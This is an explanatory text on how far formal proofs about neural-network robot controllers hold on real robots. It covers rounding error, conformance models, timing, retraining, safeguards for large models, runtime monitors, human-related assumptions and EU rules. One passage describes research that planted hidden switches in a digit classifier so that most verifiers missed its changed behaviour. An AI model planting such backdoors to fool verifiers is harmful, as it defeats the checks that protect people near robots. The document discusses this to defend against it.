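The SARA shield figures best isolate a single cause, because only the safety rule changed while the arm and the human movements stayed the same. When the arm was allowed to make low-energy contact, it recovered about four fifths of the distance it lost when it had to stop before contact.

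## From the proved model to the running robot

A closed-loop proof assumes that the network computes with exact numbers and that the arm moves as its equations predict. On the real robot, the network rounds its numbers, loads vary, some commands arrive late, the arm wears out, and engineers keep changing the software. Any of these differences can stop a correct proof from applying to the robot.

### Rounded arithmetic

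Most computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact sum is 1,008.

Every unit in a neural network adds many products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. It can also change from one run to the next, because graphics processors split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel. A different order usually changes only the last digits of the outputs, so the problem rarely shows in tests.

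Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims for a trained network. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. But the robot acts on a rounded output, which may lie outside those bounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that interval, zonotope and linear-relaxation methods can all miss values that the deployed network produces if the order of its additions is unknown.

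To test how much this matters, they hid switches that change the network's answers in a classifier of handwritten digits. One switch reacts to the precision of the arithmetic, and three react to the order of the additions. On the same graphics processor, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it received ten at a time, but 0.11% when it received one at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the precision switch or the hardest order switch, though all eight detected the easiest order switch.

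Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive a verifier, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one by accident. The attack is mainly a concern for a company that gets its network from an outside supplier. For an honestly trained network, a margin for rounding error is usually enough. If a unit adds n products, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n times the relative error of one operation, times the sum of the products' absolute values. Suppose the unit's output is a speed in metres per second, and it adds 64 products whose absolute values sum to 10. With 32-bit numbers the error is at most about 0.00004 m/s, which is too small to matter to the robot's operation. With a common 16-bit format it could reach 0.3 m/s. The verifier has to add this margin at every unit, because errors in one layer pass into the next. A hidden switch would probably be easy to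 notice in this calculation, because it adds very large numbers that cancel, which makes the margin enormous.

Engineers can also make the robot's computer always add in the same order. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network as long as they follow that order and use the same precision and rounding. A fixed order is realistic for a small controller on a simple processor. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, as a bank counts in cents. Unless a number grows too large for its storage, additions are then exact and their order does not matter.

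The deployed program also converts units, scales sensor readings and limits commands, and a mistake in any of these steps can cause a far larger error than rounding does. The proof should therefore cover the whole path from sensor reading to motor command. One way to do this is to generate the code from definitions that a proof assistant has checked, as Chevallier and colleagues did for their training loss. Engineers should also search for violations on the robot's own computer, because some failures occur only there.

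### Payload, friction, delay and wear

A heavy workpiece lengthens an arm's stopping distance. Cold grease increases friction in the joints, a busy data link delays commands, and brakes weaken with use. In the earlier barrier example, a drop in braking from 5 to 3 m/s² was enough to cause a collision despite the proof that the robot would stop. These changes increase the difference between predicted and measured motion, which goes unnoticed unless someone compares the two.

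*Conformance checking* makes this comparison systematic. A model is *reachset conformant* if every measured output lies inside the set of outputs that the model allows at that moment. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such a model in three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary model that predicts a single movement.
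2. Add uncertain terms wherever the model may be wrong, for example in the friction or the sensor readings.
3. Find ranges for these terms that keep the predicted sets as small as possible while still containing every recording.

Suppose a model predicts that an arm moving at 1 m/s needs 0.20 m to stop, and four recorded stops took 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.23 m. The smallest range for the added term that covers all four stops is −0.01 to 0.03 m. The safety proof then has to hold for every value in that range, and so for stops as long as 0.23 m.

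Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake, using eight tests in different conditions, some with a hot, wet or corroded disk. A single ordinary model fitted to six of the tests predicted the brake pressure with roughly ten times the mean squared error of models fitted to single tests. A conformant model fitted to the same six tests covered the other two as well.

The method comes with a statistical guarantee. If a fit determines p numbers from m recordings, the model covers a new case with an average probability of at least

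1 − p/(m + 1).

The stopping example fits two numbers, the ends of the range, to four recordings, so the guarantee is only 60%. Reaching 99% would take 199 recordings. The brake model has six uncertain terms and six recordings, so the guarantee would be about 14% even with only one fitted number per term. Lützow and colleagues accept that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, with more varied inputs.

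The formula also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and no number of recordings can prove that this will remain true. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, recorded a three-jointed robot pressing its tip onto a wooden board at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, five times at each speed. The model they built from these recordings covered every measurement at three speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the stronger impact tilted the robot's mounting. The model covered that speed after they added a single recording of it, but nothing in the first ten recordings had indicated that the mounting would tilt.

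The largest error that Chung and Kousik sampled for their drifting car has the same limitation. Wear is harder to notice because it is gradual, and a model that covered every stop in January may not cover them all in June, even though nobody has changed the robot. Engineers should therefore record the robot at the limits of its permitted load, speed and temperature, add a margin, and repeat the recordings as it ages.

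Optimising a controller can take a robot outside its recorded behaviour. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, recorded a six-jointed arm for about 33 minutes and fitted six models that all covered the recordings. They then used an optimiser to choose the controller's gains, which set how strongly the motors react to an error. Models that left out the delay between the computer and the joints led to gains that made the real arm unstable. For one joint, the simplest model gave a position gain 25 times the gain used in the recordings. With two models that included the delay, the optimiser avoided such gains because the reachable sets grew very large at high gains.

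A conformant model supports conclusions about where the robot can go, but it does not guarantee that the real robot is stable. Liu and colleagues therefore run the optimised controller on the robot, check whether the model covers the new recordings, and repeat the optimisation with the new data if it does not. The same procedure makes sense for a trained network, but the first runs should take place with nobody near the arm.

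### Between the samples

A proof about sampled instants needs an additional argument about the time between them, as the example of the path that jumped over the disk showed. If the gap to a person is at least g metres at two samples T seconds apart, and cannot change faster than s metres per second, it never falls below g − sT/2 in between. With a relative speed of up to 2.6 m/s, the engineers have to add 0.13 m to the required gap if they sample every 0.1 s, or about 5 mm if they sample every 4 ms. Alternatively, they can use a tool that computes the reachable set for the whole interval.

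Such a tool has to let disturbances change within a step. Suppose a disturbance can accelerate an arm by up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and the arm starts a 0.1 s step at rest. If the disturbance is constant, the arm can end the step at rest only if the disturbance is zero and the arm has not moved. But if it pushes one way for 0.05 s and the other way for the next 0.05 s, the arm also ends at rest, 5 mm from where it started. Liu and colleagues prove that holding the disturbance constant can only make the reachable set smaller. They can safely do this when they fit a model, because if the smaller set covers the recordings, so does the full one. It would be unsafe in a collision proof, so they let disturbances change within a step when they check the controller.

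Proofs in continuous time have the opposite problem, because they assume that the controller reacts immediately. In the barrier example, the arm had to brake as soon as B = v²/8 + 0.1 − d reached zero, which at 2 m/s happens at a gap of 0.6 m. If the controller checks only every 0.1 s and last checked just before that moment, the arm begins to brake at 0.4 m. It needs 0.4 m to stop, so it comes to rest just as it touches the person, and with any further delay it would still be moving when it hit them. Adding 0.1v to B restores the margin.

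Real controllers do not always run on schedule, so the proof should use the longest interval that can occur between commands. A watchdog, a timer that triggers the brakes when a command is late, can enforce this limit.

### What survives a change

Retraining, fine-tuning and compression all change a network's weights, so the old proof is about a different function. Even a tiny change can matter. Suppose compression changes one weight of the two-unit speed controller by 1%:

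u(d) = ReLU(1.01d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1.5)

The original controller commanded zero speed at every distance up to 0.5 m. The new one commands motion from just over 0.495 m, and at 3 m it commands 1.03 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. Tests at a few distances could easily miss the error below 0.5 m, which is at most 0.005 m/s.

When the weights change, engineers can keep the specification, the model of the robot and the limits on human movement, because these do not depend on the weights. They can also reuse a barrier function. Two of its three conditions concern only the starting and unsafe states, so a verifier has to recheck only the condition on motion. A shield's proof remains valid without any rechecking.

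A verifier can also bound the difference between the old and new networks. Here the outputs differ by at most 0.03 m/s at distances up to 3 m. If the old network has been proved never to command more than 1.0 m/s, the new one never commands more than 1.03 m/s, which satisfies a limit of 1.2 m/s. The bound does not help with the standstill rule, which requires a command of exactly zero, so even a small difference can break it. If the motor program treats every command below 0.01 m/s as zero, the rule holds again, but the proof must then cover that program too.

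When the hardware changes, engineers have to recheck the robot model instead. Lützow and colleagues suggest that, until new recordings exist, engineers widen the uncertain terms by a margin based on engineering judgement and check that the larger reachable sets still avoid the unsafe region. They stress that this gives no statistical guarantee. Once new recordings are available, the engineers refit the ranges and choose how much weight to give the old data. If the new ranges lie inside those that the safety proof assumed, the proof still applies. Otherwise, the engineers have to repeat the reachability calculation.

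Engineers who replace one part of a robot may not need to record the whole robot again. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, even when the parts form a feedback loop. If engineers change the brakes, they can refit the brake model alone, provided that the brake tests represent conditions in the robot. The combined model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the complete robot.

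### Networks too large for a closed-loop proof

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Developers build them by extending models that connect images with text. OpenVLA, an openly available example, has about seven billion parameters. That is over a million times as many as the mobile-robot controller in the 2026 closed-loop competition, which has two layers of 64 neurons and fewer than 5,000 parameters. No controller in that competition had more than 1,000 neurons, and Chung and Kousik trained networks of up to 240.

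Vision-language-action models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Like any camera-based network, they take inputs that no formula fully describes, and a closed-loop proof would also have to cover every instruction a person could give. Some also generate actions from random numbers, so the same image can lead to different movements.

Recent work therefore attaches safeguards to the large model instead of verifying it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a safety filter and describes two earlier ones based on control barrier functions. One corrects the model's actions at run time to avoid collisions, and the other enforces rules that depend on what the objects are. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses moving hazards, a situation closer to that of a robot beside a person. *Pre-VLA* (2026) applies run-time verification to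 the same kind of model.

A filter can leave the large model unchanged, but its corrections may interrupt a planned movement. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies barrier constraints inside the model, during the steps in which flow matching turns random numbers into an action.

Like other shields, these methods work with a network of any size, but they need the positions of people and objects, which often come from another unverified network. A collision filter also checks only for collisions, so it would not, for example, stop a robot from handing someone a knife blade-first.

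*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the final decision to a network small enough to analyse, with two layers of 32 units. This network reads the safety sensors directly. It also receives a summary of the context as a list of numbers within fixed limits, so a verifier can consider every summary it might receive. A typical property would be that the network never outputs a command to drive forward when the sensors detect an obstacle within half a metre. The method of finding safe regions is probabilistic, and the property covers single decisions, so a safety claim for the moving robot would still need a closed-loop argument. The design shows how a robot could use a large model for its task while leaving the safety decision to a network that current verifiers can analyse.

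### Monitoring the proof's assumptions

Since recordings cannot establish that a model will always hold, the robot should keep checking the assumptions while it works. Some checks are simple:

| Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The network and code are the verified versions | compare checksums at start-up | do not start |
| Readings stay within the verified range | test every reading | limit the reading or stop |
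| Commands arrive on time | watchdog timer | brake |
| Payload and friction match the model | compare measured motion with the predicted set | slow down, then stop |
| The brakes are strong enough | test stop at the start of each shift | lower the speed limit or repair |

Capping a sensor reading can keep the robot within the range its proof covers without stopping it. The small controller trained with a bias of −0.384 was proved safe for gaps of up to 3 m, but it breaks the rule at much larger gaps because it has no top speed. If the program replaces every reading above 3 m with 3 m, the command never exceeds 2.62 m/s. That speed requires a gap of about 2.04 m, so the controller is also safe at every gap beyond 3 m.

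Comparing the robot's motion with the model takes time because measurements are noisy. Suppose the proof assumes braking at 4 m/s² or more. An arm that starts to brake at 1 m/s should then slow to 0.92 m/s or less after 20 ms. If the sensor shows 0.95 m/s, the brakes seem to deliver only 2.5 m/s². But if each speed reading can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, this estimate can be wrong by 1 m/s². After 100 ms the possible error falls to 0.2 m/s², but by then the arm has used up much of its stopping distance. A monitor that waits for the better estimate may therefore react too late, but reacting earlier will raise more false alarms.

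An alarm during an emergency stop is of little use, because the robot has no stronger brakes to switch to. Engineers should instead test the brakes while nobody is near, for example with a short stop after the arm picks up a new workpiece. The alarm should also go off before braking falls below what the proof assumes. If the proof requires 4 m/s², engineers could take the robot out of service once a test stop shows less than 4.5 m/s², to allow for measurement error and for wear before the next test.

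## Where people fall outside the guarantee, and how to assess the claim

Engineers can test a robot's brakes before each shift, but they cannot test the people who will come near it that day. Someone may run, crouch behind a bench or lean on the arm, and a proof covers this only if the specification does. SARA shield, the run-time safeguard that limits contact energy, is a useful example because its developers state their assumptions openly. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, they assume that

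- sensors measure each person's posture within a known error and delay;
- no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s;
- people do not actively move into a harmful contact;
- the model of the surroundings contains everything that could trap someone;
- the arm follows its planned path within a known error.

### People who move too fast or stay out of sight

The guarantee assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, so it doesn't cover someone who runs towards the arm. If the person runs at 2.5 m/s, the separation distance S(v) for an arm moving at 1 m/s rises from 0.78 to 1.05 m. An arm that received its stop command at 0.78 m would still be moving at about 0.32 m/s when the runner reached it, even with perfect sensors. Proving the guarantee for 2.5 m/s would prevent this, and the arm could still work, but it would have to slow down for people farther away. The runner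 would gain little, because their own speed accounts for 2.5 m/s of the 2.8 m/s impact speed.

A person who trips may move faster still, since a head that drops freely by 1 m reaches 4.4 m/s. Requiring the arm to be at rest before any such contact could keep it from working whenever someone is nearby. The second property that Beckert and colleagues prove suits this case better, because it limits the arm's speed at contact however the person moves, and so limits what the arm adds to the impact. But their model of "any" motion covers the movements found where people and robots work side by side, so an assessor should ask whether it includes falls.

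A child hidden behind a bench breaks the assumption that sensors measure everyone's posture. The child is missing from the human occupancy set, so assuming a higher human speed does not help. Treating the space behind the bench as occupied might keep a nearby robot arm from ever moving, so moving the bench or adding a sensor behind it is usually better. Even a child in full view may be at risk if the system expects adults, because a child's face can be at table height, where adults have their hands. With a blunt tool, SARA shield's energy limit for a face is less than a quarter of its limit for a hand.

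Unusually large people can also fall outside the guarantee. SARA shield's check for clamping uses the 95th percentile of body dimensions, and about one person in 20 is larger than that in any given dimension. The developers assume that someone informs the system when a particularly large person works beside the robot. A stronger property that uses a larger body size would be practical, because even treating every contact as clamping reduced the distance the arm covered in simulation by only about a tenth.

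### When a stopped robot is not safe

SARA shield's fallback is to stop the robot completely, which does not help a person whose hand the arm is pressing against a table. In the developers' tests, the separate response to a lasting squeeze depended on a force sensor at the end of the arm. A sensor there does not measure the force on a hand caught between two links farther up the arm.

A stronger property could require the force to fall below the pain limit within half a second of contact. The robot could still work, but it would have to back away or relax its joints, and the engineers would need to verify those movements too. An arm that backs away may hit someone behind it, and a heavy arm with relaxed joints may sink onto the hand.

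The shield handles some difficult cases of clamping. If the arm is 7 cm above a table, a hand 4 cm thick fits underneath, but two stacked hands do not. The shield therefore treats body parts that may touch as one part, with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy limits. It does not account for a trolley parked behind the worker, because its model of the surroundings contains only fixed objects.

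A person who walks into a stationary arm violates the assumption about harmful contact. The developers give a typical effective mass of 0.6 kg for a hand, based on the draft of the ISO standard. At 1.6 m/s, such a hand carries about 0.77 J, more than the 0.49 J the shield allows a blunt robot in contact with a hand. A property that made the arm move away would create new risks for anyone on the other side. Padding, rounded edges and a resting position away from walkways are safer remedies.

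A patient who leans on a robot while standing up needs it to keep holding on. If the robot freezes, the patient is stuck half standing, and if it lets go, the patient falls, so the assumption that the robot can reach a safe state by stopping fails. Forbidding contact would make the task impossible, so the engineers need a different property, such as keeping the supporting force between a lower and an upper limit until the patient is seated. The fallback is then to lower the patient slowly, and verifying it requires a model of the patient's weight, balance and strength. If the patient's knees give way, preventing a fall may take more force than the patient's body can bear, and no controller could then keep within both limits.

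### A sharp tool in the gripper

Energy limits work only if the system knows the shape of whatever the robot is holding. Near a hand it could trap, the arm from the SARA shield experiments is limited to 0.48 m/s with a blunt tool and about 0.1 m/s with an edged one. A robot that picks up a knife while still using the blunt-tool limit could move almost five times too fast.

Engineers can avoid this mistake by always using the limits for sharp tools. In the developers' simulations, this barely reduced the arm's progress, because clamping was seldom possible. With three sharp shapes, the arm covered an average of 92.5% of its unrestricted path, 0.1 percentage points less than with a blunt tool. The reduction would be larger in tasks where hands are often between the arm and the table.

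Slower movement does not protect a person who swings a hand into a stationary blade, because the hand's own kinetic energy of 0.77 J is about twice the shield's limit for contact between a free hand and an edged tool. A planner could also require the blade to point away from people or stay covered while anyone is within reach. This would restrict the robot's work much less than a ban on sharp tools.

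### How people change once they know the robot

SARA shield's developers recorded human movements beside a stationary robot. People who have seen an arm stop in front of them hundreds of times may behave differently, such as by reaching past it without looking or stepping into its path on purpose to make it pause.

A worst-case proof remains valid as long as people stay within its assumed limits, but an estimate based on earlier recordings may become inaccurate if people behave differently, even within those limits. For example, the failure rate calculated for the camera-based version of SARA shield depends on how long the person is in the arm's path. The rate was only just below the team's target, so it could exceed the target if people trust the robot and stay in the path slightly longer.

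There is little evidence on how people adapt to the robot. SARA shield's arm worked about as efficiently in the trial with people beside the moving robot as in simulation. The developers take this as a sign that its performance does not depend much on whether people are aware of the robot, but the arm's efficiency does not show whether people came closer or moved faster.

In Pereira and colleagues' user study, people who worked with the verified planner came to understand the robot's movements better, yet felt less safe than those who worked with the fixed zone. This is some evidence that understanding a robot is separate from trusting its protective stops. The study lasted only three days, which is too short to show how people behave after months, when they may rely on a stop that comes too late.

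Engineers can keep recording after deployment and compare people's speeds, distances and time near the arm with the original data. If the new values are higher, the engineers should recalculate the statistical bounds and check whether the assumed speed limit still holds.

### Harms that no collision property covers

A robot that hands a patient the wrong medicine can satisfy every property discussed so far. Engineers could add a rule that the gripper opens only if the code on the package matches the prescription. They can prove that a short program follows this rule, but the proof does not show that the pharmacy put the right tablets in the package.

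A protective stop can cause harm if the robot drops or spills what it is holding. Thumm and Althoff's shield may brake a joint at 10 rad/s². For an object 0.8 m from that joint, this is a deceleration of 8 m/s², close to the acceleration of gravity. A grip strong enough to carry a cup of hot coffee may be too weak for such a stop, and the coffee may spill even if the grip holds. Engineers could limit the braking when the robot carries something dangerous, but the arm would then need more distance to stop.

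Robots can also cause stress without touching anyone. The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to reduce operators' physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible and to avoid a work rate set by the machine. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A verifier can check that the arm stays under a speed limit as it approaches a person, but not whether the approach frightens them.

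### How to assess a claim

An assessor who receives a claim that a robot is "provably safe" can work through five steps.

**1. Scope of the claim.** The assessor should find out which starting states, human movements, sensor errors and times the claim covers, and whether it is about the training loss, the network, the closed loop or a shield. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a useful guide. It distinguishes local properties from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. A proof that a network still recognises a car when one particular photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees is local, so it does not cover any other photograph.

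**2. Listing the assumptions.** The standard requires clearly defined attributes for the set of possible inputs. Its example for a face detector includes a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. A person detector needs a similar description. If that description covers only "standing adults, at least 70% visible", the claim does not include the child behind the bench.

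**3. Ask for the evidence behind each assumption.** A citation of a standard shows where a number comes from, but not that it describes this workplace. The table suggests evidence to request, with a matching test for the final step:

| Assumption | Evidence to request | Test at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| People approach at up to 1.6 m/s | recordings from this workplace, some of them made after months of use | move a dummy towards the arm at 1.5 m/s, then at 2.5 m/s |
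| Sensors locate everyone within a known error | errors measured on site, with people kneeling or partly hidden | move a dummy out from behind the bench |
| The model contains everything that can trap someone | a dated survey of the workcell | park a trolley near the arm |
| The system knows the shape of the tool | a list of permitted tools and a check at each tool change | fit a sharp tool without informing the system |
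| The arm follows its planned path | recordings with the heaviest permitted load | stop from top speed with that load |

**4. Re-running the verifier.** The assessor needs the weights, the property and the verifier's settings, and should first confirm that the weights match those on the robot. An inconclusive result does not prove the property.

The assessor can also test the verifier on a claim known to be false, such as that the two-unit speed controller never commands more than 0.95 m/s at distances from 1.4 to 1.8 m. If the verifier proves this claim, either the verifier or the file is faulty. The assessor should also check that some real situations meet the proof's conditions. If a typing error makes the smallest permitted starting gap larger than the largest, no starting state meets the conditions and every property is trivially true.

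**5. Testing at the edges.** The assessor should test just inside and just outside each limit, using dummies and never people. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the arm always stops before contact. If the moving arm touches a dummy approaching at 1.5 m/s, which is within the speed limit, and every other assumption is met, the claim is false. At 2.5 m/s, which is above the limit, the claim does not apply, but the arm's speed at contact shows how serious such a case could be.

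### What standards and law ask of learned safety functions

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess a neural network during its design, validation, deployment and operation. It covers both stability under small input changes and reachability, meaning whether an AI system can enter a given set of states. It does not set a safe distance between a robot and a person.

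ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and AI used to design safety functions. A camera network that supplies people's positions to a shield is part of the safety function. A learned controller behind a conventional shield is protected equipment, so it needs less safety evidence of its own. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the report as current.

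ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification with the same title, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The proposal for Part 2 covers both learned safety functions and conventional protection for AI systems. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the EU's agency for safety at work (EU-OSHA, 2025). Manufacturers must define the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. The machine must not change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A separate shield fits this requirement well because training the network does not alter the shield's limits. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger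 or permit protective movements, which could include releasing a trapped hand.

The European Union adds further requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep these data available for a year. A reachable set can help prove that a robot stays within its movement space. However, the requirements for control systems do not mention mathematical proof, so a proof is only one part of the manufacturer's evidence.

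Some machines need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses conformity. The European Parliament lists six such categories, two of which involve machine learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure a safety function, and the other machines with such systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that manufacturers in these categories cannot certify their own products.

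Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term may cover only networks that keep learning after sale, or it may also cover networks whose weights stay fixed after training. Only the broader reading would cover verified networks, because their weights must stay fixed for the proof to apply. The two categories probably do not apply if a conventional shield ensures safety and the network only performs the task, but they may apply if the shield relies on a learned camera model.

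Official guidance may settle some of these questions. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on the two machine-learning categories. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the European Commission plans to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026, and only draft chapters are available so far.

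The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties and changed the rules so that they no longer apply directly to machines under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to that Regulation, including risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The duties for uses on the AI Act's separate high-risk list, which includes emotion recognition, apply from 2 December 2027.

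*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of the AI systems concerned. It notes that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards to show that such a system meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. From January 2027, a learned person detector that performs a safety function in a new machine must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. The more detailed requirements may not apply until August 2028.
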